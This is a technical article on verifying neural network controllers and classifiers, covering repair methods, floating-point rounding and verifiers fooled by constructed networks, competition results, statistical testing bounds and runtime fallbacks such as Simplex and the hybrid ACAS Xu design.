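| Method | Knew the unavoidable states | Proven safe | Time | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 seconds | 8% |
| Retraining loop, same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 seconds | 97% |
| Retraining loop, ReLU networks | Yes | Yes | 29 minutes | 48% |
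| Added patch network, one ReLU network | Yes | Verifier couldn't run | 88 seconds, repair only | 1% |
| ReachECO, considering only full braking | No | Yes | 19 seconds | 13% |
| Further reinforcement learning | No | No | 47 seconds, repair only | 41% |

The retraining loops changed much of the controllers' behaviour even though the training data included safe examples from the original controllers. The average reward of ReachECO's controllers rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair, so their task performance did not suffer. The patch network changed behaviour the least, but it started from a controller that was already safer, and the verifier didn't support the patched architecture. Before choosing a repair method, a developer should check that the verifier supports the architecture it produces.

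All these tasks have few state variables, and the search becomes slow when a repair requires looking many steps ahead. With a smaller set of starting states, ReachECO took 163 seconds without information about unavoidable crashes and 3 seconds with an exact description of them.

### Using the verifier during training

A developer who knows the property in advance can use verification while designing the network. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*, Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024) train a controller that has to be stable together with a Lyapunov function, V, which assigns a number to each state. If V falls at every step, the system settles down. Certified training normally uses a single bound for each region. Splitting regions during training tightens the bounds, so training can improve the parts where the proof fails.

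The competition includes a simulated quadrotor benchmark trained by this method. Each property covers a ring of states in which V lies between two values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 properties within time limits totaling about 36 minutes. They proved 68 and found counterexamples to the other 12, so training with a verifier does not replace the final check. Some of the violations may arise because the benchmark uses a small neural network to approximate the quadrotor's motion. No other tool proved any of the properties, so the choice of verifier still matters.

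Another competition benchmark, cersyve, includes safety certificates for control systems before and after fine-tuning. Six of its 12 networks satisfied their properties and six did not. We would expect this split if fine-tuning had repaired every certificate, but Ladner and colleagues don't say which networks passed.

Using a verifier during training slows each round of training, but it can reduce the number of failed proofs and repairs later. The extra computation is most likely to be worthwhile when the property covers a wide region, its wording is unlikely to change, and the developer expects to retrain the controller several times.

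## Checking that a proof holds for the deployed network

A proof may not hold for the deployed network because the deployed code rounds its results, so it computes a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed. The verifier may also have a bug. A developer can check a counterexample by running the deployed code on it, but checking a proof requires other evidence.

### How rounding changes a network

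Most verifiers treat weights and inputs as real numbers with unlimited precision. Deployed code usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and rounds after every operation. Manino and colleagues give an example with the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows if x is a real number. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003, so a proof that SoftSign never decreases does not hold for the code.

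The order of operations can also change the result. Around 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Numerical libraries choose the order that runs fastest on a given machine. Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, doesn't contain enough detail to settle such questions.

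Rounding can invalidate a proof only if it changes the output by more than the proof's margin. In the two-unit network from the first section, the margin is 0.1 and the rounding error is below a millionth. Deeper networks are harder to assess because later layers can magnify an error. Rounding changes a sum of 50 terms by at most about 3 millionths of the terms' combined size. For a network shaped like ACAS Xu's, with inputs between −1 and 1 and no added constants, the total error is below 0.003 if the sizes of the weights into each unit add up to at most 2. If they add up to as much as 10, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 200. The real error would probably be tiny, but the developer would need a better method to prove it.

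### Networks that mislead verifiers

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) showed that the problem affects ordinary trained networks. They searched for images that a complete verifier had certified as robust but that the network classified differently after a permitted change. They also constructed a network that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

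In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network so that MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier, failed to detect it. They combined numbers of very different sizes, as in the sum above, so that the verifier's arithmetic lost the term that mattered. Slightly changing the weights at random defeats this attack, but the researchers expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

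*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) goes further by attacking verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. Such a verifier bounds the exact real-number output, but the deployed code may produce a different one. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the operations. A unit that outputs 1 when the operations run in one order and 0 in another can trigger the change. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

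The constructed networks mainly matter to developers who buy a network or let outsiders train it. Checking for unusually large weights and intermediate values would expose the simplest of these networks. Jia and Rinard's result matters to every developer, but developers can guard against the problem by requiring a margin larger than the rounding error.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

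The same problem arose in the annual competition in 2025. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice, with and without a small tolerance. The only difference in the rankings was that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

A tolerance can also make two opposite answers count as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that a property that holds as written may fail when its constraints are relaxed. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample to lie exactly within the input region and apply the tolerance of 0.0001 only to the output.

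For example, suppose the two-unit network's output must stay below 0.50005. The property holds because the maximum output is 0.5. A tool that returned x = 0.5 as a counterexample would still get full points, since the output there is 0.00005 short of a violation. A tool that proved the property would lose no points either. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on how the reference software rounds.

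### False proofs and invalid counterexamples

In 2026, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together, so these totals don't show how many penalties were for false proofs, though the results for each benchmark give some indication. Only a false proof endangers a safety claim, because running the network exposes an invalid counterexample.

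A wrong answer on a property that holds must be an invalid counterexample, but a wrong answer on a violated property may be either a false proof or a counterexample that failed the check. NeuralSAT proved 390 of the 418 safeNLP properties that hold, so at most 28 of its 86 penalties on that benchmark concern them. Across these and its eight penalties on SoundnessBench, at least 65 of the 94 concern violated properties. The totals don't show how many of those were false proofs.

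A fairly harmless possible explanation is that a tool finds a real violation but returns an input that rounding has pushed just outside the region, which the new rules don't allow. The competition reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same version of NeuralSAT, so its developers may not have adapted it to them. This would not explain any false proofs, so anyone relying on NeuralSAT should check its answers in the published result files. The same applies to nnenum, which received 54 of its penalties on safeNLP.

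The tool ACT received three penalties on ACAS Xu properties that hold, so those penalties were for invalid counterexamples. Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. α,β-CROWN's single penalty, on SoundnessBench, could be for either an invalid counterexample or an incorrect claim that a property holds.

A lack of penalties can also be misleading. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT claimed proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received the top score, but on CIFAR-100 it had proved only 35 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127. The transformer benchmark's creators had removed most images with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but on the distribution-shift benchmark it proved all 64 properties that hold and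 received penalties on seven of the eight that don't. A tool that claims proofs too readily would produce this pattern, although seven invalid counterexamples would give the same totals.

### Tests with known answers

The organisers can normally detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this by constructing problems whose answers are known in advance.

SoundnessBench uses a simple feedforward network and a residual network, both built from standard operations that most verifiers support. It contains hidden counterexamples that gradient attacks rarely find, so a verifier's own attack is less likely to find the violation first and hide a fault in its proof procedure.

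SAT ReLU uses 100 random logical formulas, half of which have a solution. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer and one input per logical variable. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample therefore exists only if the formula has a solution. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, settled all 100 cases correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties. Small rounding errors may explain some of these, because a counterexample's second output must be zero or less, with no tolerance.

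These tests cannot reveal a bug in an operation they don't use, such as a transformer's attention layer. The organisers have not yet used the known answers for scoring, although they plan to explore this. A developer can already score verifiers against the known answers, and can plant counterexamples in networks with the same architecture as the one to be certified.

### A verifier written by an AI tool

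Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 1,947 proofs, 1,161 counterexamples and no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. They also work on nnenum, which received 58 penalties, so a longer history of human development does not guarantee fewer penalties.

Vibecheck's results show that an AI-written verifier can be fast and can agree with established tools on a wide range of problems, but they are weaker evidence that its proofs are always right. Only a violated property can expose a false proof, and a simple attack usually finds the violation before the proof procedure matters. SuperSimple's attack alone found 1,007 violations. The harder cases for vibecheck were the 39 violations it found on SoundnessBench and at least 22 others that α,β-CROWN found and vibecheck did not. A tool that wrongly proved 1% of such properties would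 still have more than a 50% chance of producing no false proofs on these 61.

Familiar problems may also have helped. Fifteen of the 24 benchmarks in the main track have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, so developers could compare a new tool's answers with earlier results and fix any disagreements. This is sensible, but it gives less assurance about the tool's answers on a new network. These limits aren't specific to AI-written tools, and they also apply to the record of PyRAT, which had no penalties either.

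### Accounting for rounding in the bounds

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor. They don't claim this for graphics processors, which PyRAT can use for larger networks.

As Szász and colleagues showed, this doesn't cover rounding in the deployed code. The verifier also has to widen each sum by the largest rounding error the code could make, whatever order it adds the terms in. For the sum with 100 million, this allowance is about 36, so the verifier could no longer prove that the result is 1. A network with small weights would lose much less precision, at least if it has few layers.

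Developers can make this check easier by fixing the order of operations in the deployed code. They can also use integer weights and values, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no number overflows. If there are few enough possible inputs to check them all, developers can avoid the problem entirely by running the final code on each one on the target processor.

### Verifying the code itself

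Another option is to analyse the program instead of the idealised network. Software verifiers for C can model 32-bit arithmetic exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong.

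The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. They also had trouble with functions such as tanh, whose exact results depend on the library, and supplying the code for these functions barely helped. ReLU networks avoid this difficulty because they need only addition, multiplication and comparison. For now, these tools are better suited to checking individual pieces of code than to proving a property of a whole network.

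### Proofs that a second program can check

A proof certificate is a record that lets a separate, simpler program check a verifier's result. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a common form based on Farkas' lemma, although the paper only outlines experiments for its proposed verifier. This form of certificate lists a non-negative multiplier for each linear constraint. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that the variables cancel and leave a contradiction.

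To certify that the two-unit network's output stays below 0.6, assume that some input gives u − 2v ≥ 0.6. If x ≥ 0, then u = x, and the constraints are:

x − 2v ≥ 0.6

v − x ≥ −0.5

v ≥ 0

If x ≥ 0, adding the three constraints gives 0 ≥ 0.1, which is impossible. If x ≤ 0, then u = 0, so the first constraint becomes −2v ≥ 0.6, and adding v ≥ 0 twice gives 0 ≥ 0.6, which is also impossible. The certificate consists of the split at x = 0 and the multipliers (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2). The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own.

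In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac and colleagues (2022) added proof certificates to the verifier Marabou. On ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced certificates in almost all cases and took only slightly longer than without them. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2026) use a proof format that records the tree of splits and works with several verifiers. They tested their checker on 400 problems involving 16 networks.

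The size of a proof depends on how much of the reasoning it stores. With roughly four constraints per ReLU, an ACAS Xu network needs about 1,200 multipliers, or 10 KB, for each case. One of the properties that Katz and colleagues proved took about 1,240 splits per network, so its proof would be about 12 MB for each network. Checking each case takes about as many multiplications as running the network once. Even if exact fractions made this a thousand times slower than ordinary arithmetic, checking the full proof would take about a minute.

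However, the limits on each unit's input also need proof. At worst, each of the 300 units would need two new certificates in every case, so the proof would grow to about 7 GB and take about ten hours to check. Storing only the splits would take a few kilobytes, but the checker would then have to find the contradictions itself.

Certificates guard against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier. They don't cover rounding in the deployed code unless the constraints account for it. They are not yet standard, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

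### Agreement between tools

Until certificates are widely available, a developer can check a proof with a second verifier, ideally one that shares as little as possible with the first. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both use the library auto_LiRPA, so a bug there could affect both. PyRAT represents sets of values differently, so it would be a better check. It settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties in 2026, so confirming the proofs for a small controller takes little extra computation. On CIFAR-100, however, PyRAT proved only 88 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127, which leaves at least 39 proofs unconfirmed. Even when two verifiers agree, they may share an error, such as ignoring the deployed code's rounding.

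### Qualifying the verifier for aviation

DO-330, the companion to DO-178C that covers software tools, sets out how to show that a tool is reliable enough for its purpose. It has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Because a verifier can miss errors in the aircraft's software but cannot insert them, it needs only TQL-5 for software at levels C and D. At levels A and B, it needs TQL-4 if the developer uses its results to justify skipping other verification or development work, and TQL-5 otherwise.

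At TQL-5, the developer specifies what the tool must do and tests that it does this in the setting where it will be used. How the tool was written matters little, so vibecheck's origin would not rule it out. TQL-4 also requires evidence about the tool's requirements and design, which a research team may not have. Qualification applies to a particular version and setup, so updating the verifier or the graphics software may mean repeating some of the work.

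A tool needs qualification only if nothing else verifies its output. If the verifier produces proof certificates, a developer can therefore qualify the checker and leave the verifier unqualified. This is likely to be easier when the certificates are short enough to check, because the checker is usually much smaller than the verifier and changes less often.

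## Comparing proof with statistical testing

A developer who can't get a proof, or can't justify relying on the verifier that produced it, can instead run the network on many random inputs and calculate how often it could still fail. This works for any network that a computer can run. Extremely strict safety requirements call for a huge number of tests, but a small network runs fast enough to complete them. It is much harder to ensure that the test inputs match the ones the network will receive in service.

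### The 3/n bound

Suppose a random input from normal operation violates the property with probability p. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. If p were above 3/n, that chance would be below e^(−3), or about 5%. So after n tests without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

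The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. A network with a failure probability above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean a network that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure probability of 3/n or less, because that chance also depends on how likely the network was to meet this bound before the tests.

The same calculation applies to hours of operation. A developer would need about 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure to show a rate of at most 10^-9 failures per hour, a common requirement for critical aircraft systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000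 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian calculation in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and the observer can be 95% sure only that it will last the next 53. They also defended the strict requirement of 10^-9 failures per hour, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

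Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. A developer who retrains a network on the failures found by random testing should expect the same pattern.

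Running several versions and taking a vote doesn't avoid it either, unless the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same data may well fail together too.

### Why a small network is easier to test

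Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and that a tester can run much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing for the ten-hour requirement would take only 16 days. They doubted this would help with real-time systems, which usually need most of their computer's capacity and produce answers that take time to check.

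ACAS Xu's networks don't have these problems. The system issues one advisory per second, so a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour allows about 2.8 × 10^-13 failures per advisory. Showing this takes about 11 trillion tests, which would take about 30 hours on a graphics processor running 100 million evaluations per second, or 16 years on a desktop processor. Checking the answers is also easy because the property is just a few inequalities.

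But the result is only as good as the choice of test inputs. A claim about one advisory in several trillion depends on how often the rarest encounters happen, and nobody has flight data covering hundreds of thousands of years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up and the method for judging the answers are trustworthy. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that testing has a fixed numerical limit such as 10^-4. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

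### What random samples miss

If the inputs that violate a property fill 10^-8 of the input region, a million uniform samples have only about a 1% chance of hitting one. A 95% chance would take 300 million samples. The violating set can still extend noticeably along every input. With five inputs, a box that covers 2.5% of each input's range fills about 10^-8 of the region. For ACAS Xu, 2.5% of the distance range is about 1,500 feet.

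With more inputs, volume becomes a very poor guide to how much of each input's range a box covers. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, a box that covers 99% of every input's range fills only 4 × 10^-14 of the region's volume.

The competition tool SobolBox illustrates how the number of inputs affects statistical testing. It searches for the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and claims that a property holds only if the range it finds excludes a violation. Ladner and colleagues report that it made 204 such claims without a penalty, and complete verifiers confirmed at least 203 of them. It also received two penalties, so at most two further claims were false. But all except one of the 204 claims came from benchmarks with five or fewer free inputs. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 free inputs, it identified none of the 418 properties that hold.

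A violation that random tests can't find may not matter if the real inputs follow the same distribution as the tests. If one input in 100 million violates the property, a component that runs once a day will have a violation about once in 270,000 years, and one that runs once a second will have one about every three years of operation. A fleet of 1,000 components running continuously at once a second would have one about every 28 hours. So the developer has to multiply the probability by the number of uses before calling a violation rare.

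This argument fails when something makes the violating inputs more common in service than in the tests:

- An attacker looks for them deliberately. On the sentence classifiers, a simple gradient attack found more than three times as many violations as SobolBox did.
- In a feedback loop, the network's own outputs affect its next inputs. ACAS Xu, for example, can turn an aircraft back into an intruder's path. Independent random positions don't reproduce this, so the tester has to simulate whole encounters.
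- The environment changes. If a new route makes the violating inputs 1,000 times more common, a probability of 10^-8 becomes 10^-5.

A proof remains valid in all three cases as long as the inputs stay inside the region. Its drawback is that it doesn't account for how rare violations are, so one harmless violation in a corner of the region makes the property false.

### Bounding the outputs by conformal prediction

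Conformal prediction uses random samples to find limits that the outputs will probably stay within. The developer runs the network on m random inputs and gives each output a score, such as its distance from a typical output. The ℓ-th smallest score becomes the limit. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, state the guarantee as

Pr[ Pr[new score ≤ limit] > 1 − ε ] > 1 − B

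The inner probability is over a new random input, and the outer one is over the random draw of the original sample. B is the value at 1 − ε of the cumulative beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. If the limit is the largest score, then ℓ = m and B = (1 − ε)^m, which is the formula behind the 3/n bound. With 3,000 samples, the developer can then be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of new outputs exceed the limit. If the developer discards the largest score as an outlier and uses the next one, they need about 4,750 samples to make the same claim.

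Hashemi and colleagues apply this to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. They need a single guarantee that covers all the outputs together, because a separate guarantee for each pixel would be useless. With 250,000 pixels and a 0.1% chance of error for each, the error probabilities add up to far more than 100%.

The simplest version draws a box around the outputs, but with so many outputs the box is too loose to be useful. Hashemi and colleagues get a tighter set in three steps:

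1. Run the network on one set of random inputs and find the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest convex shape that contains them.
2. Build a substitute for the network by adding a block that clips any output outside the hull. Every output of the substitute is then certain to be in the hull.
3. Use conformal prediction on a second set of random inputs to bound the difference between the substitute and the real network, and enlarge the hull by that amount.

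In an earlier version, the substitute was a small trained ReLU network that the verifier NNV had to analyse, and NNV ran out of time or memory when too many pixels could change. The new version worked when the whole image could change, on networks for street scenes and medical scans. Hashemi and colleagues say that deterministic verifiers can't handle networks of this kind. NNV and its successor n2v both offer conformal methods, but the competition tables don't show which of the tools' answers came from those methods.

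The guarantee assumes the changes to the image follow a distribution chosen in advance. Hashemi and colleagues introduce the problem as one of adversarial inputs, but an attacker doesn't draw changes at random. An attack could therefore still change the label of a pixel that the method classifies as robust. The method is better suited to sensor noise, if the developer has measured how the noise behaves.

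### What reusing the samples costs

The 3/n bound is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. "Probably" refers to the confidence level and "approximately" to the small violation probability that remains. A developer needs more samples for the same guarantee if they use the samples to make choices as well as to test the result.

| Claim, at 95% confidence, that the violation probability is at most 0.1% | Samples needed |
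|---|---|
| One network, no failures | 3,000 |
| One network, at most one failure | 4,750 |
| Each of 20 retrained networks, no failures | 6,000 per network |
| A linear formula for a network with five inputs, with its error limit fitted to the same samples | 11,900 |

The third row accounts for 20 versions giving a bad network 20 chances to pass. If every version had a failure probability of just over 0.1%, the chance that at least one would pass 3,000 tests would be about 64%. The developer also needs new samples for each version, because a network trained on its old failures will tend to pass the old tests. A sound verifier's proof is as reliable for the twentieth version as for the first.

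The last row comes from the scenario approach, which applies when the developer fits something to the samples by solving a convex optimisation problem. The linear formula has seven adjustable numbers: five coefficients, a constant and an error limit. More adjustable numbers require more samples, because a flexible formula can fit the samples closely and still be wrong elsewhere. Conformal prediction avoids this increase by fitting the formula on one set of samples and the error limit on another. The second set needs only 3,000 samples, however complicated the formula is.

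### Estimating very rare violations

All these methods need more samples as the violation probability falls. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapt multi-level splitting, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to violating the property. The method then works up through a series of levels:

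1. Draw random inputs and set the first level so that, say, a tenth of them score above it.
2. Copy those inputs and move the copies around in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the level.
3. Set the next level so that a tenth of the copies score above it, and repeat until the level reaches a violation.

The violation probability is the product of the fractions, so eight levels of one tenth each give 10^-8. With 1,000 inputs per level and 100 steps per copy, the calculation takes under a million runs of the network. If the copies behave like independent samples, the typical error is about 27% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 1.4 billion runs for the same accuracy.

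Splitting gives an accurate estimate only if its small steps can reach every part of the region above each level. Suppose most high-scoring inputs surround a harmless peak, while the real violations lie in a narrow spot surrounded by low scores. The copies will gather around the peak, and the estimate will be much too low. Splitting therefore has no guarantee like the 3/n bound, which holds however the network behaves.

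Any violation the method finds is certain, but Webb and colleagues acknowledge that when it finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate. They report that the method matched formal verification on benchmark problems and scaled to larger networks. It is most useful for networks a developer already knows are imperfect. A complete verifier would return a counterexample both for a network that fails on one in a thousand inputs and for one that fails on one in a billion, whereas splitting can distinguish the two.

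### Measuring the violating volume

A verifier can also bound how much of the region violates the property, without sampling. It divides the region into cells and tries to prove, for each cell, either that every input satisfies the property or that every input violates it. The violating volume is at least the total volume of the cells proved to violate the property, and at most that total plus the volume of the undecided cells.

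In the two-unit network from the first section, the output exceeds 0.4 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is 10% of the region from −1 to 1. If the verifier finds the exact range of outputs in each cell, the limits narrow as follows:

| Width of each cell | Least violating share | Greatest violating share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.125 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0.0625 | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 0.03125 | 9.4% | 12.5% |
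| 0.015625 | 9.4% | 10.9% |

Unlike a statistical bound, these limits hold with certainty. The developer can use them without knowing the full input distribution. For example, if no part of the region is more than 100 times as likely as it would be under uniform sampling, and at most 10^-8 of the region violates the property, then the probability of a violation is at most 10^-6.

The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, because undecided cells collect along the boundary between safe and violating inputs. With one input, that boundary is a few points. With five inputs, halving the width of the cells can multiply the number of boundary cells by 16 while only halving their total volume. Reducing the undecided share from 10% to 0.1% takes about seven halvings, which can multiply the number of cells by up to 270 million. With two inputs, seven halvings would multiply it by up to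 128.

An exact answer is even harder to get. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV's exact analysis can construct the complete set of counterexamples. Measuring that set requires adding up the volumes of all its linear pieces, and even one volume can be very hard to calculate exactly when there are many inputs. If the system rounds its inputs and there are few enough combinations to check, the developer can count the violations instead.

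For larger problems, developers often do better to prove what the verifier can prove and sample the rest. Suppose the undecided cells account for at most 1% of the inputs met in operation. If 3,000 samples from those cells, drawn in proportion to how often each situation occurs, produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the inputs there violate the property. This amounts to at most one in 100,000 of all inputs. Without the proofs, establishing the same bound would take 300,000 samples.

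### When to use proof and when to test

Testing is enough when the requirement is modest and the developer has good data about the inputs. If one violation in 10,000 uses is tolerable, 30,000 tests without a failure support the claim that the network meets that limit, whatever its size. Proof is better when an attacker or a feedback loop could lead the network to rare inputs, or when nobody knows how likely those inputs are. It is an option only if the developer can specify the region of inputs to check and the verifier can handle it.

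Testing can also cover the whole system, including the sensors, the surrounding software and the aircraft's motion, while a proof usually covers only the network. Suppose a simulated system has ten collisions per million encounters, and only one of them involves a violation of the network's property. Repairing the network and proving that it satisfies the property would prevent only that one. Random simulation of ACAS Xu revealed near-collisions that the proofs of its properties had not ruled out. If a developer has the resources for only one method and does not yet know the causes of failure, they should choose whole-system testing.

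A proof is more valuable once failures are too rare to observe in testing, but the developer should still allow for the chance that it doesn't hold for the deployed network. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) described proof as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the system has no faults of the relevant kind. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that a proof holds for the deployed network, and that the network would fail at most once in a million uses if the proof were wrong. The overall probability of failure per use is then at most 1% of 10^-6, or 10^-8.

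The 99% in this calculation also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. Without such a record, a developer can't justify a very high figure, so tests remain necessary even after a successful proof. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 similarly highly recommends probabilistic testing alongside formal proof at its strictest level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, although another part of the standard acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability through such testing.

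## Runtime fallbacks as a substitute or a complement

Developers can also leave a network unverified and limit the harm it can do in operation. A monitor checks the network's output or the current situation, and a simpler function takes over when the check fails. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the simpler function, which are often much easier to verify than the network.

### Switching while the backup can still cope

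Control engineers call the basic version of a runtime fallback a Simplex architecture. It combines an untrusted controller (here the network), a trusted backup controller, a monitor, and a rule for switching between the controllers. The network has control most of the time because it performs better. The backup can be slow or overcautious, as long as it is safe.

Simplex works only if every switch happens while the backup can still keep the system safe. A state is recoverable if the backup can start from it and avoid every unsafe state from then on. The monitor lets the network act for one more period only if every state that could result is recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state will then stay in recoverable states, whatever the network does. This argument doesn't involve the network's weights, so it applies to networks of any size and still holds after retraining.

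In the earlier example, a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres if it brakes immediately. If the monitor checks once a second, the network could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared between checks. In that second the gap would shrink by 21 metres and the closing speed would rise to 22 metres per second, so braking would then take another 48.4 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback whenever the gap is below 69.4 metres. With ten checks a second, the threshold falls to 42.8 metres, and the network keeps control in many more situations.

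The threshold also depends on how hard the vehicle can brake. If a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the threshold with one check per second is about 102 metres, so a monitor set for dry roads would switch too late. A fallback therefore needs an accurate model of the environment just as much as a closed-loop proof does.

### Correcting single actions

An action filter leaves the network in control but replaces individual actions that would be unsafe. If the system has a finite number of states and actions, a program can work out in advance which actions are safe in each state. A filter that uses this information to block all other actions is called a shield.

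For continuous systems, developers can use a control barrier function, h, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter picks the action closest to the network's choice that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(current state)

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. For the car, h can be the distance left over after full braking, which is the gap minus v²/10 at a closing speed of v. With a gap of 60 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, h is 20. If the network wants to coast for a second, h will fall to 0. The filter allows this if γ is 1, but the car must then brake fully from the next second on. If γ is 0.2, h has to stay at 16 or more, so the filter brakes at about 3.9 metres per second squared straight away.

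Full braking keeps h constant in this example, so the filter can always allow at least one action. For a system with many variables, finding a function with this property can be as hard as verifying the network.

### The aviation standard for fallbacks

ASTM International's current standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents run-time assurance, its term for a monitored fallback, as an alternative to design-time assurance, which means evidence from development. ASTM intends run-time assurance for functions that developers did not build to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. The earlier edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), was limited to unmanned aircraft.

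According to AI Standards Hub's page on the standard, the run-time assurance components must themselves meet the design assurance level that the safety assessment sets. If a failure could be catastrophic, the developer may have to build the monitor, switch and backup to level A. This is a lot of work, but the usual methods apply because these parts can be conventional software.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the 2017 edition of F3269 to learned components. It accepts that the component may still behave unexpectedly, and recommends using formal methods to show that the surrounding architecture contains that behavior. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from Boeing and the FAA, explained the reasoning behind the standard's revision. The FAA engineers' involvement suggests some official interest, but it doesn't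 commit the agency to accepting any particular design. Since EASA will not initially accept networks at levels A and B, a developer should ask, before paying for a fallback, whether it would lower the level assigned to the network.

### How the hybrid ACAS Xu combines proof and fallback

A fallback is especially effective if the developer knows in advance where the network is wrong, and a verifier can provide that information. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), a team that included Airbus engineers, designed a version of ACAS Xu around this idea in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They used the lookup table as the specification because the authorities already recognised it. The system uses the network's advisory wherever a verifier has proved that the network matches the table, and an extract from the table everywhere else. A check module determines which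 part of the input space the aircraft is in and selects the network or the extract accordingly.

The table's grid values divide the input space into about 36.8 million boxes when all five inputs vary. Damour and colleagues considered only intruders at the same altitude and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the aircraft and 414 for the intruder, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. The network passes in a box if every advisory it can give there matches the table's advisory for at least one of the box's corners. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so the network has to give that one.

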